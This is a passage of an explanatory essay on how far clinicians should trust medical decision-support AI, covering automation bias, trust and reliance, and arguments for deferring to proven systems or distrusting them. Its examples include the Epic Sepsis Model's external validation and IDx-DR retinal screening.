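# How far clinicians should trust medical AI, and who should decide

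## What trust means when a clinician uses a decision-support system

A decision-support system is software that gives a clinician a diagnosis, a risk estimate, an alert or a recommendation, and leaves the decision with the clinician. Hospitals have used simple versions for decades, such as programs that warn of harmful drug interactions. Newer systems learn from past patients' data. They read scans, predict which patients will deteriorate and answer questions about a medical record. They are often right, but clinicians usually can't tell from the output alone when they are wrong.

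A doctor who is not a radiologist is on night duty in an emergency department, about to read a chest X-ray. Software has already drawn a box around a faint line near the top of the left lung and labelled it a possible pneumothorax, meaning air has leaked between the lung and the chest wall. This case is invented, but *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026), a review of 140 studies, describes real AI that worked like a second reader for clinicians outside radiology who had to interpret emergency chest films.

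Suppose the line is only a fold of skin. If the doctor accepts the box, she may put a drain into a chest that does not need one. This is over-reliance, following advice that she should have rejected. Now suppose the lung has collapsed, but she dismisses the box because the software flagged three skin folds earlier in the week. This is under-reliance, rejecting advice that she should have followed, and the patient may go home with a leak that grows. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. This is hard because she learns whether the advice was right only afterwards, if at all.

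The software can also mislead her by drawing no box, because she may then search the film less carefully than she would have on her own. Psychologists attribute such errors to automation bias, the tendency to favour automated output over information that contradicts it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, gives the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which the automated cue becomes a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Acting on a wrong prompt is an error of commission, and missing a problem because no prompt came is an error of omission. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants made both. Over-reliance differs slightly from automation bias. A doctor may follow a wrong box after studying a film that would have fooled a radiologist too, and bias then poorly explains her mistake.

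### What the clinician sees, and what she can check

The X-ray software is an assistive system. It marks a film that a clinician is about to look at anyway, so she can check the mark against the film. An alert for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, is harder to check. The prediction software combines entries from the patient's record into a score, so there is no single image to compare the alert with. The alert also appears while the nurse or doctor is busy with something else.

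The American Medical Association, which publishes the codes for medical services in the United States, classifies software by its output in *CPT Appendix S*, revised in May 2026. Assistive software supplies relevant data and leaves all interpretation to the physician. Augmentative software derives something new, such as a risk score, but draws no conclusion from it. Autonomous software interprets the data on its own, at one of three levels. At level I it recommends a diagnosis or treatment, which a physician must accept or reject. At level II it gives the physician a reasonable opportunity to stop it before it acts. At level III it starts treatment by itself and continues until somebody intervenes.

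An "autonomous" system at level I is still decision support in the ordinary sense, because nothing happens until a clinician approves it. The larger change comes at level II, where doing nothing counts as consent. At level III, the physician mostly checks results afterward, typically over many interventions. The scheme exists for coding and payment and was not designed as a theory of trust, but it is widely used. Only one AI-classified code existed in 2021, and the editorial panel has since accepted 43, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*.

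Language-model systems, which generate text in response to a request, fall into more than one of these classes. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes ChatEHR, a Stanford tool that lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record. One physician there credited it with finding buried information that helped a team reach a definitive cancer diagnosis. The same article describes a pilot in Utah in which a chatbot renews prescriptions, although physician associations have objected to removing human oversight. ChatEHR is assistive and the Utah system is close to autonomous, though both use the same kind of technology.

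A language model gives the clinician fluent prose, usually when she asks for it. She can check a summary against the record, but the summary was supposed to save her from reading the record. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 paper on infectious-disease consultation, warned that users easily overlook a model's confabulations (false statements it makes up) because people tend to defer to automated aids. Newer models may make up less, but clinicians still have much the same ways of catching what is made up.

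US law treats some decision-support software differently depending on whether a clinician can check its recommendations. A 2016 statute removed some of this software from the legal definition of a medical device, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates such devices, explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). One condition, as the law firm Cooley summarizes it in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), is that the software must let a professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the recommendation itself. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) reports the FDA's position that software for time-critical decisions might not allow such a review, and adds that the agency has not defined "time-critical". A clinician could receive an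 alert with a good explanation but have no time to read it before the patient needs treatment.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on people who work with machines, gives a standard definition of trust. It describes trust as an attitude, the expectation that a system will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. If a doctor could see for certain that a lung had collapsed, she would not need to trust the system, and if nothing depended on its answer, she would have no reason to ask whether to trust it. In medicine, much of the vulnerability falls on the patient, who may be given a chest drain because the doctor trusted the system.

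Reliance is the behaviour of letting a system's output influence or determine a decision. Lee and See distinguish it from trust using a chain from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow, which they often do not. A clinician may trust a system but lack the minute it takes to open it. She may also trust it but trust her own judgement more. An earlier study by Lee and Moray found that operators left automation off when their trust in it fell below their confidence in themselves.

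Researchers differ on where to draw the line between trust and reliance. Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023), in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, trace much of the work on trust in AI to a 1995 model by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, which defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can monitor that party. Strong and colleagues use a version of this definition. Defining trust this way puts it much closer to the act of relying and makes it rather hard to describe a clinician who relies on a system unwillingly.

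Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center, received an alert that one of her patients had sepsis. She was sure the alert was wrong and that the algorithm had not accounted for his leukaemia. She drew his blood anyway, at some risk of infection to him, because she understood hospital rules to require it unless a physician approved an exception. The test came back negative. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* retells the story from a 2023 Wall Street Journal report. It also includes the hospital's reply that the protocol is recommended, not required, and that nurses should use their judgment and call the physician. Whichever account of the rule is right, Beebe relied on an output she distrusted, and a hospital that looked only at her actions would have wrongly concluded that she trusted it.

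Her position may not be rare, though the figures come from a nurses' union with an interest in the issue. National Nurses United surveyed 1,042 registered nurses, and 24% said AI had prompted them towards choices they believed were against their patients' interests. Of that group, 17% could override the algorithm, 31% could not, and 34% needed permission from a physician or supervisor, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

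The gap between attitude and behaviour also affects how to read the research. Only 57 of the 140 studies that Strong and colleagues reviewed measured trust explicitly, and 41 of those relied mainly on self-report, such as survey scales. But what clinicians say about a system is weak evidence of how they use it. In *Trust in Clinical AI*, Browne, Bakker and colleagues therefore treat behaviour as a separate measure and divide it into asking for a recommendation and following it. They also cite BoneXpert, a program designed to take over the rating of bone age from X-rays. Of the radiologists who use it, 82% still assess the images themselves to some degree, so reliance can be partial.

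Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a system, and of the people and institutions behind it, that would justify a clinician's trust. Research on trust between people identifies three such properties: ability, benevolence and integrity. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (Wong, Han and colleagues, 2025) matches ability to a system's performance (whether it can do the task), benevolence to its purpose (whether it puts patients' and care teams' interests first) and integrity to its process (whether it follows established procedures and safeguards). Software has no goodwill of its own, so judging its purpose means judging the company that built it and the hospital that installed it.

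Clinicians can trust a system more or less than it deserves. US hospitals widely adopted a sepsis-prediction model from Epic, a maker of electronic health records, and later evaluations found it substantially less accurate than the marketing had claimed. According to Scientific American, Epic responds that studies in clinical settings found better outcomes with the model and that a second version performs better. Reputation is one reason for such mismatches, since clinicians may trust a product because they value the brand, as Browne and colleagues observe. The stakes also affect trust. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* reports a small survey of 57 respondents in acute care, in which 75% expressed trust in AI for stable ward patients and 44% for critically ill patients in intensive care. Some of that drop could reflect a sound guess that AI does worse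 on sicker patients. Some of it probably reflects the harm an error could cause, which is a reason to check the software more but not evidence of how accurate it is.

### Misuse and disuse

These ideas are older than medical AI. Wong and colleagues date the first study centred on trust in automation to 1987, when Muir proposed a model for calibrating people's reliance on decision aids. Ten years later, Parasuraman and Riley defined three terms that the field adopted. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads people to monitor it poorly or make poor decisions. Disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a task without regard to how this affects the people who work with the system.

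Lee and See open their review with cases from transport and industry in which people trusted automation too much or too little. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and failed to take manual control as it flew them into a crash. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not notice that the navigation system had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Wong and colleagues find both problems in medicine. They cite the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose software faults caused severe harm when operators relied on it too heavily, and alert fatigue, in which clinicians override most medication warnings because so many of them are useless.

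False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley explain that there are so many because designers often ignore how rare the condition is. Suppose a condition affects one patient in a hundred, and an alarm goes off for nine in ten patients who have it and one in ten who do not. Among 1,000 patients, the alarm goes off correctly for 9 and falsely for 99. Eleven in twelve alarms are false, though the maker can truthfully advertise 90% accuracy. A nurse who learns to ignore this alarm is responding sensibly to her experience, but she will also ignore the 9 correct alarms.

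Managers can make this worse. Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that he estimates about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. He said hospital policy still requires bedside staff to evaluate every one, which takes them away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser says it tests the systems rigorously and leaves decisions to care teams. If Mitchell is right, the problem is better described as abuse than as misuse or disuse, and changing his attitude would not fix it.

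For patients, the danger of misuse is the loss of critical intervention, in which a clinician stops or corrects a wrong output before it does harm. Adam Hart, a nurse in Nevada, intervened in this way, by his own account, after a sepsis flag appeared for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse told him to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone and feared that, because her kidneys were failing, the fluid would end up in her lungs. He refused, the charge nurse insisted, and a physician who overheard them ordered a drug to raise the patient's blood pressure instead. The hospital declined to discuss the case. The intervention depended on Hart looking at the patient, recognising the conflict and being willing to disobey, and it might have failed at any of those points.

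Disuse is the opposite danger. Clinicians leave an available system unopened, or ignore it out of habit, and patients lose whatever benefit it had. Some systems offer little benefit. UC Davis Health piloted BioButton, a chest sensor that tracks vital signs, for about a year and then dropped it. Nurses had found its alerts vague, and the hospital concluded that it had no clear advantage over existing monitors. Ignoring a BioButton alert probably did patients very little harm, but ignoring a box around a real pneumothorax could seriously harm a patient.

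### The goals, and the parties with a say

Researchers and clinicians disagree about which attitude would best protect patients from both dangers. One proposal is to trust a proven system without checking each output. Unlike blind trust, this depends on evidence that the system deserves it. Another is to distrust a system, judging that it does not deserve reliance, until it earns more trust. (Lee and See use "distrust" for any trust that falls short of what a system can do.) A third is calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the system is, either overall or for the case at hand. A fourth is to aim for something other than trust, such as good joint performance by the clinician and the software.

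Several groups besides clinicians have a stake in how far a clinician trusts a decision-support system. Clinicians are responsible for the decision at the bedside, but vendors decide what the software shows them, and hospitals write the protocols that can turn a suggestion into an order. Regulators decide which products need review before sale, and patients are the ones injured when the advice fails or nobody reads it. These groups judge trustworthiness by different criteria, according to *MDEF-AI*, a 2026 paper on evaluating such systems. A system that satisfies its vendor and its regulator may therefore still give a nurse good reason to doubt it.

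## The case for trusting a proven system without checking every output

Some people argue that once a system has proved reliable at a task, a clinician who checks every output wastes time and may make some of her decisions worse. They still expect her to have good grounds for trusting the system, but not to check each result. This position is narrower than "blind trust", which hardly anyone defends under that name.

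### Why deferring might be more accurate

The argument comes from philosophical work on human experts. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, calls it the track-record argument and credits it to Raz and Zagzebski. Suppose a system reads a certain kind of scan correctly more often than the doctor using it, and she can't tell its correct readings from its wrong ones. Each time she overrules it, she replaces a more reliable judgement with a less reliable one. A compromise between the two judgements risks a smaller loss of the same kind. Under the resulting rule, which Lange calls AI preemptionism, the user should let the output replace her own reasons for or against a conclusion, instead of adding it to them.

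The argument is weaker if the doctor and the system make different mistakes. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, cites a Max Planck study of more than 40,000 diagnoses across 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups of AI systems were more accurate than 85% of the doctors, but groups that combined humans and AI did better still, because their errors partly cancelled out. This supports pooling opinions, but it is weaker evidence for having one busy doctor glance over one output. In some trials, AI working alone has outscored doctors who had its help.

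Lange rejects preemptionism, the view that a doctor should let a reliable system's verdict replace her own reasoning. The system may lack a fact that the doctor knows, and she may assume from its good record that it has already taken the fact into account. Human experts often hesitate or contradict themselves when they are out of their depth, but software usually gives no such warning. A doctor who replaces her own reasoning with an unexplained verdict is also left with no reasons at all.

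Lange proposes that users defer by default, with four exceptions. A clinician should not defer if the case lies outside the domain in which the system was validated, if there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or if she has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider. Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse who refused to start fluids because he had seen a dialysis catheter, would fall under the last exception if the sepsis software had no record of the catheter. Lange offers this rule as an alternative to full deference, but it gives defenders of unchecked reliance most of what they want, because the clinician watches for the exceptions and otherwise doesn't redo the system's work.

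### Trust as reliance without monitoring

Lee and See define trust as an expectation, but in *In AI We Trust Incrementally*, Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2019) make not checking part of the definition. On their account, a person simply trusts an agent if she is willing to rely on it to do something that serves her goal, and plans to do so without gathering or processing further information about whether it can. Simple trust requires no belief about the agent. Their example is a tourist who follows a stranger's hand gestures to a hotel without speaking the language.

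On this account, an agent is trustworthy if it has properties that are objective reasons to rely on it without checking. Reflective trust is the belief that an agent is trustworthy, which a person can hold while still checking it. Paradigmatic trust combines that belief with the willingness to stop checking, so it can follow a period of checks. For example, a doctor has paradigmatic trust if she tests a system on two hundred old scans, finds that it does well and then stops testing it.

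The usual practical reason to stop checking every output is the time and effort it takes. Ferrario and colleagues think an assessment of trustworthiness should weigh the chance of success, the benefit if the system succeeds, the harm if it fails, and the time and effort of checking, without requiring a guarantee that the system will perform. Two equally accurate systems can therefore deserve different treatment. A hospital might reasonably let one sort routine scans unchecked and still have a pharmacist check every chemotherapy dose from the other.

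Ferrario and Loi, in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022), apply the account to physicians and describe four types:

| | Monitors little | Monitors a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Has good grounds to believe the system is trustworthy** | Trained physician, who has used it many times, knows its error patterns and has discussed its logic with the engineers | Careful physician, who finds it useful but thinks it needs supervision to avoid obvious errors |
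| **Lacks such grounds** | Naive physician, who goes by colleagues' casual praise or a pleasant interface | Sceptical physician, who started the job days ago and has never used it |

A naive physician who trusts blindly and a trained physician with a justified policy of not checking both accept results without a second look, but they came to do so in different ways. For the best kind of trust, Ferrario and Loi require that the system's trustworthiness cause the physician to believe it is trustworthy, and that this belief cause her to monitor it less. A physician who has read good test results in a journal does not qualify if she wishes she could check the system but her job doesn't let her. That excludes a good deal of unchecked reliance in hospitals, where the reason is often lack of time.

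Clinicians can also monitor a system more or less closely. *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* treats the level of trust as a measure of how efficiently a person relies on a system, given the resources she uses to monitor it and the benefit she expects. On this account, a radiologist who rereads one scan in twenty would trust the software a great deal, though not completely.

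### Trust in software and trust in its makers

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to talk about trusting software. *When the Algorithm Speaks First*, which credits the objection to Hatherley, explains that people trust a colleague, who can betray them, but only rely on a bridge, which can fail but can't betray anyone. On Hatherley's view, clinicians can rely on an algorithm but can't trust it, because it makes no commitments. The definition that Ferrario and colleagues use avoids this problem because it doesn't require the trusted party to make commitments. But it also barely addresses what anyone owes the clinician, so if she stops checking and the system fails, the blame seems to fall on her alone.

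On a richer account, trust is a grant of discretionary authority, the authority to settle a question that the rules leave open. Suppose a doctor used to decide from her own observations whether a frail patient should have a certain treatment, and now goes largely by a colour-coded risk score. She has handed the score some of her discretion because she predicts that the software will do its job and believes that it ought to, given what it is for. Software can't bear an obligation, but by inviting her trust, the people who design and install it take on a duty to her to make sure it works as intended.

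This account also sets conditions for sound trust. Take a tool that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. The clinician should know exactly which question she is handing over and have good reasons for doing so, such as the tool making fewer errors than she does or making decisions more consistent across a ward. She should also be able to learns those reasons, which she can't do if managers are quietly using the same tool to compare clinicians' performance. Staff give the tool too much authority if they use it for a purpose nobody designed it for, or stop questioning it when they suspect it is wrong.

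Starke and colleagues, in *Intentional machines* (2022), argue that a medical AI system carries the intentions of those who made it, and they divide trust into judgements about reliability, competence and intentions. A clinician may therefore trust a system indirectly, because she trusts its developers and the people who control its quality. Interviews suggest that clinicians need more than this. In *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, a study of tools for diagnosing rare diseases, interviewees said they also needed to trust the tools' performance. Obstetricians and midwives in *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance* (2024) put a tool's proven clinical results ahead of any moral judgement of its developers.

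### What would count as proof

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that the common demand for a system to explain itself before anyone trusts it doesn't solve the problem of trust. If a second program produces a heat map showing which parts of an image led to a diagnosis, the doctor needs a reason to believe the heat map, because she can't follow that program's workings either.

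Under their alternative, computational reliabilism, a physician is justified in believing a result if it comes from a reliable process, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They imagine a program, dose-AI, that calculates chemotherapy doses. Medical staff are justified in trusting a particular dose because dose-AI is reliable, even if nobody can reconstruct how the program calculated it.

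Four kinds of evidence support the claim that a system is reliable. The first is verification and validation, in which developers compare the program's solutions with known solutions and its results with experimental data. The second is robustness analysis, which tests whether a result reflects the core features of the model or is an accident of how it was built. If a trivial change in dose-AI's assumptions doubled the dose, the program would fail this test. The third is the history of earlier successes and failures, and the fourth is the judgement of experts who know the field. Durán and Jongsma take this list from work on computer simulations and say that it will need additions for medical AI.

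A hospital cannot work out from the list how much evidence is enough. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma accept that they have not ranked the indicators or named them all, and say that different evidence supports different degrees of trust. That seems honest, but it means somebody else has to set the threshold for calling a system "proven".

Doctors already use many treatments and tools without fully understanding how they work. They prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain. Durán and Jongsma point out that physicians are responsible for their use of MRI scanners without fully understanding them. London, whose argument appears in *Putting explainable AI in context*, writes that the opacity of powerful machine learning is "not radically different from routine aspects of medical decision-making". He thinks patients suffer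 when demands for explanations take priority over careful testing. *Epistemic authority and medical AI* (2025) objects that deferring to AI on these terms would put practical reasons ahead of reasons for belief and turn medicine into an empirical practice without theory. London would presumably reply that much of medicine is already like that.

Laboratory tests are probably the closest comparison. A doctor who receives a potassium result acts on it without inspecting the analyser, and repeats the test if the result makes no sense for the patient. She can do this because the laboratory regularly runs samples with known values through the machine, which shows the same day whether it is reading correctly. Many AI systems have no equally convenient check. A hospital may wait weeks to find out whether a prediction was right, and may never find out if staff treat the patient because of the prediction.

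Durán and Jongsma say that physicians should not blindly follow the recommendations of even a reliable system. In their example, an algorithm predicts sepsis in a premature baby. One physician gives antibiotics at once, for safety, while another waits for symptoms, also for safety, because antibiotics have side effects. Both can believe the prediction and still disagree about what to do. In their reply to reviewers, they add that physicians should be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and whether the input data are good. Their argument justifies believing a reliable system without an explanation, but it doesn't show that clinicians should stop looking at the results.

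### Retinal screening without a physician

Some clinics already use a system whose output no physician reviews. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels at the back of the eye. A staff member in a primary-care clinic photographs the patient's retinas. If the pictures are good enough, the software either detects more than mild retinopathy and refers the patient to an eye specialist, or gives a negative result and recommends that the patient come back in 12 months.

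The FDA's announcement described a study of 900 patients with diabetes at ten primary-care sites. The software gave the right answer for 87.4% of those with more than mild retinopathy and 89.5% of those without it. So it missed about one in eight patients who had the condition and referred about one in ten who did not. A specialist will catch the unnecessary referrals, but nobody will catch the missed cases until the next screening unless the patient notices symptoms first.

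A second look by the clinic's own doctor might not help much, because family doctors usually have little training in reading retinal photographs. Sending every photograph to a specialist would catch more errors, but it would also bring back the bottleneck that keeps some patients from getting screened. For many patients the alternative is no eye examination that year, and a test that finds seven cases in eight looks good by comparison.

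The task also suits unchecked use unusually well. The software answers one question about one disease, it can give only two answers, and retinopathy usually progresses slowly enough for annual screening to make sense. A sepsis alert has none of these advantages. The clinic still has to ask patients about their symptoms and eye history, because the FDA said that people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss or floaters, or with a history of laser treatment or eye surgery, should not use the software. This is an example of Lange's first exception. The study also describes the version that the FDA reviewed in 2018, so it can't show how well the software works today with a particular clinic's camera, staff and patients.

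### Where a good average misleads

A system can be better than a doctor on average and worse for some patients. Suppose it correctly diagnoses 95% of one group of 900 patients but only 70% of a smaller group of 100, for a total of 925 out of 1,000. A doctor who is right 90% of the time in both groups gets 900 right, so by the track-record argument, she should defer to the system. If she does, the larger group gains 45 correct diagnoses and the smaller group loses 20. Berz gives this as a reason not to base a legal duty to follow AI on its overall performance. She also argues that if a system is known to do worse for a certain group, a patient in that group may have a right to be told before consenting.

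This objection is serious, but it does not clearly favour checking by individual clinicians. A doctor who sees three patients from the smaller group in a month has little chance of noticing that the system does worse for them. She might blame bad luck or the difficulty of the cases. A hospital could find the pattern by comparing results across thousands of patients, if it records the right information and looks for differences between groups.

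A proven system can also become less reliable. Ferrario and colleagues argue that a program that keeps learning cannot be as trustworthy as one that doesn't, unless somebody adequately controls the learning. A program that never changes can get worse too, if the hospital buys a new scanner or begins to treat different patients. Berz cites studies in which widely used hospital models missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries. She traces such failures to models that are trained on old patient records and do badly with unusual patients, such as those with abnormal vital signs, for whom mistakes often matter most.

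*From understanding to justifying*, a 2024 paper on forensic evidence, makes explicit that computational reliabilism allows for occasional errors and misclassifications as long as the system is reliable overall. A doctor may therefore be fully justified in trusting a system that is wrong about a particular patient. A defender of unchecked trust can reply that the same is true of blood tests and of the doctor's own judgement. On this view, unless she has information that distinguishes this case from the ones the system gets right, checking only adds a less reliable opinion.

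A clinician may not know whether she has information the software lacks until she looks. Hart had no reason to doubt the sepsis protocol until he looked at the patient. Lange's fourth exception works only if clinicians keep examining patients closely enough to notice evidence the software lacks, and a policy of not checking makes that less likely. This is the hardest objection to answer for bedside systems. It is weaker for retinal screening, where the clinic's staff would usually see little in the photograph that the software had missed.

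### Moving the checks to the hospital

The best reply to the first two problems is that someone should keep monitoring the system, but it need not be the clinician. Ferrario and Loi distinguish checks before clinical use, such as comparing a system with physicians on test cases, from checks during use. A hospital can do much of both. It can test the system on its own patients before switching it on, compare error rates between groups, test again after an update and withdraw the system if it gets worse. Local testing matters because a system's reliability can differ between hospitals. Durán and Jongsma note that Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York and Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen.

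Berz reaches a similar position from English negligence law, which asks whether a doctor acted reasonably. She argues that a doctor is not negligent merely for declining to follow a machine with better statistics. In her view, doctors should have a duty to use or rely on AI only when an institution has endorsed the system and they have enough information about it, both before adoption and when reading individual outputs. This moves part of the burden of justification to those who design, approve and endorse the software. But Berz still holds the clinician responsible at the point of care, so her argument supports institutional checks in addition to clinical judgement.

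Ferrario and Loi point out that the public usually trusts a doctor using AI, not the AI by itself. That pair is trustworthy partly because the doctor is ready to question suspicious outputs. They describe an apparent paradox in which people can trust the AI only if they trust its users not to trust it completely.

Institutional monitoring is also slow. It finds patterns after enough patients have been harmed or nearly harmed, so it protects later patients better than the current one. It can also fail altogether, and a clinician who took her hospital's adoption of Epic's sepsis model as proof of its accuracy would have had less reason to trust it than she thought.

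Unchecked use can remove the evidence a hospital needs to monitor the system. If nobody reads the retinal photographs of patients with negative results, the hospital won't learn which of those results were wrong. It could send a random sample, perhaps one in fifty, to an eye specialist and track the misses. This would take far less work than checking every photograph, and it would give staff current evidence for acting on the other forty-nine.

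## The case for distrust until a system has earned reliance

The argument for leaving outputs unchecked covers only systems that have proved reliable. Hospitals have also installed systems with very little independent evidence behind them, and the clinicians who got their alerts couldn't know whether to heed them. Defenders of distrust think such clinicians should distrust a system until someone shows that it deserves reliance.

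Distrust of medical AI comes in at least three versions. In the mildest, a clinician distrusts a system only until there is adequate evidence for it. In a stronger version, the clinician is habitually suspicious of every output, even from a system with a good record. In the most extreme, the clinician refuses to use AI at all.

Refusal to use AI is uncommon. In 2026, 81% of physicians used AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023, according to the American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*. That figure covers any use, so a doctor who lets software draft her notes might still refuse its diagnoses. Some people may refuse for reasons that better accuracy wouldn't address, such as the threats to privacy and shifts of power within hospitals that *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (Sparrow and Hatherley, 2019) describes. But refusal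 is hard to defend as a view about reliability, because no test result could change it.

### Distrust as more than a lack of trust

Peters and Visser (2023) argue in *The Importance of Distrust in AI* that treating trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, as researchers usually do, misses what a user needs to catch errors. More trust reduces disuse by making people more willing to rely on a system, but lowering trust makes them less willing to rely on any of its output, right or wrong. Suppose a system is right 90 times in 100, and a doctor who used to follow all its advice loses some trust and now follows a random half. On average, she avoids 5 errors but rejects 45 correct answers. She needs a way to identify the 10 wrong answers, which low trust alone doesn't provide.

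Peters and Visser prefer a view from organisational research, in which trust and distrust are separate attitudes. Trust comes from expecting some benefit and distrust from expecting some harm, so a person can have plenty of both. Distrust makes people wary and watchful, which is different from simply lacking confidence. A nurse might trust a sepsis alert to catch patients she would miss on a busy ward, but distrust it for patients with leukaemia, like the one Melissa Beebe was treating. Peters and Visser recommend "healthy distrust", which means being critical of a system's outputs without rejecting the system.

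Part of the case for distrust comes from psychological experiments in which distrust had useful effects. In work by Posten and Gino, people in a distrustful frame of mind remembered more, and in one of the studies people in a trusting frame of mind accepted more misinformation. One proposed explanation is that distrust makes people think of alternatives and of details that don't fit. Considering these would help a doctor whose software has suggested a diagnosis.

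The usual way of measuring trust could hide such an effect. The most widely used questionnaire on trust in automation has twelve statements, five of them about distrust. Researchers often reverse the scores on those five and add all twelve into one total, although a later analysis suggested the questionnaire measures two related things. If a hospital added a warning that made clinicians better at spotting errors, the total might not change, and the hospital could wrongly conclude the warning had done nothing.

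The evidence is still thin, as Peters and Visser admit. Many of the studies they cite concern online banking, shopping or laboratory memory tasks. They also say that researchers have yet to work out what makes distrust healthy, since it can be as misplaced as trust. Distrust is plausibly a separate attitude from trust, but these studies don't show whether encouraging it would make doctors catch more wrong outputs.

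### The Epic Sepsis Model

There is firmer support for distrusting a system until it has earned reliance, and much of it comes from one product. Epic released its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals began using it. The software calculated a risk score for each patient every 15 or 20 minutes from data already in the record. Hospitals had mostly Epic's own figures to judge it by until June 2021, when University of Michigan researchers published a test of the model on their own patients.

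Epic and the Michigan team both measured accuracy by the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) explains this as the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect model scores 1 and a coin flip 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team got 0.63 on close to 40,000 hospitalisations.

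The AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients, but the number of cases it misses also depends on the score at which a hospital sets the alarm. With the alarm set at 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 18% of hospitalisations and still missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of flagged patients had sepsis or later developed it during their stay, so staff would have to evaluate eight of them to find one case.

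The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap between the two AUROCs to how Epic defined sepsis. Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition of sepsis was not the clinically meaningful one. A doctor could therefore have found no error in Epic's figure and still misjudged how much the alerts would help her.

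A later Michigan study of 77,000 patients found that the model's accuracy depended heavily on timing. Over the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a septic patient above a non-septic one 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when the researchers used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, when they used only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspected that the model was picking up signs of clinicians' suspicion, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). If so, the model would add very little for a doctor who had already ordered a blood culture.

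Epic disputed the 2021 findings. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, quotes its reply that the researchers had chosen a low alarm setting, suited to a team that wants to flag more possible cases, and that a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. That is true, but a higher setting can't catch any of the patients the lower one missed, and it would usually miss more. Epic also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. The researchers had cited the same 183 patients as evidence against the model, because they made up only 7% of the sepsis cases. Both readings are fair. Finding those patients would have taken almost 7,000 alerts, or about 38 for each one.

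Elsewhere, Patel and colleagues combined data from eleven sites and got an average of 0.65, with individual hospitals between 0.54 and 0.72. Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* describes a more favourable study at MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, in which the warnings reached clinicians before symptoms became visible. A model that ranks patients poorly on average might still help a hospital that uses it well, but a clinician elsewhere couldn't have assumed that it would help hers.

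IBM's Watson for Oncology gained a reputation before there was much evidence to support it, and its reliability varied between hospitals. Sparrow and Hatherley recall that early reporting was wildly enthusiastic and that the later reception was more mixed. They add that developers had clinically validated few of the promising diagnostic AI systems of the time.

### The second version, and a model for children

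Epic has since released a new version of the model, which it says it began developing in February 2021, before the Michigan results came out, according to the AI Incident Database's *Report 3012*. The new version uses an international consensus definition of sepsis, as Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reported in 2022, and hospitals can tune it using data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

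In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. It beat the original at every site, with AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92. It still performed well when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis, a test the original had failed.

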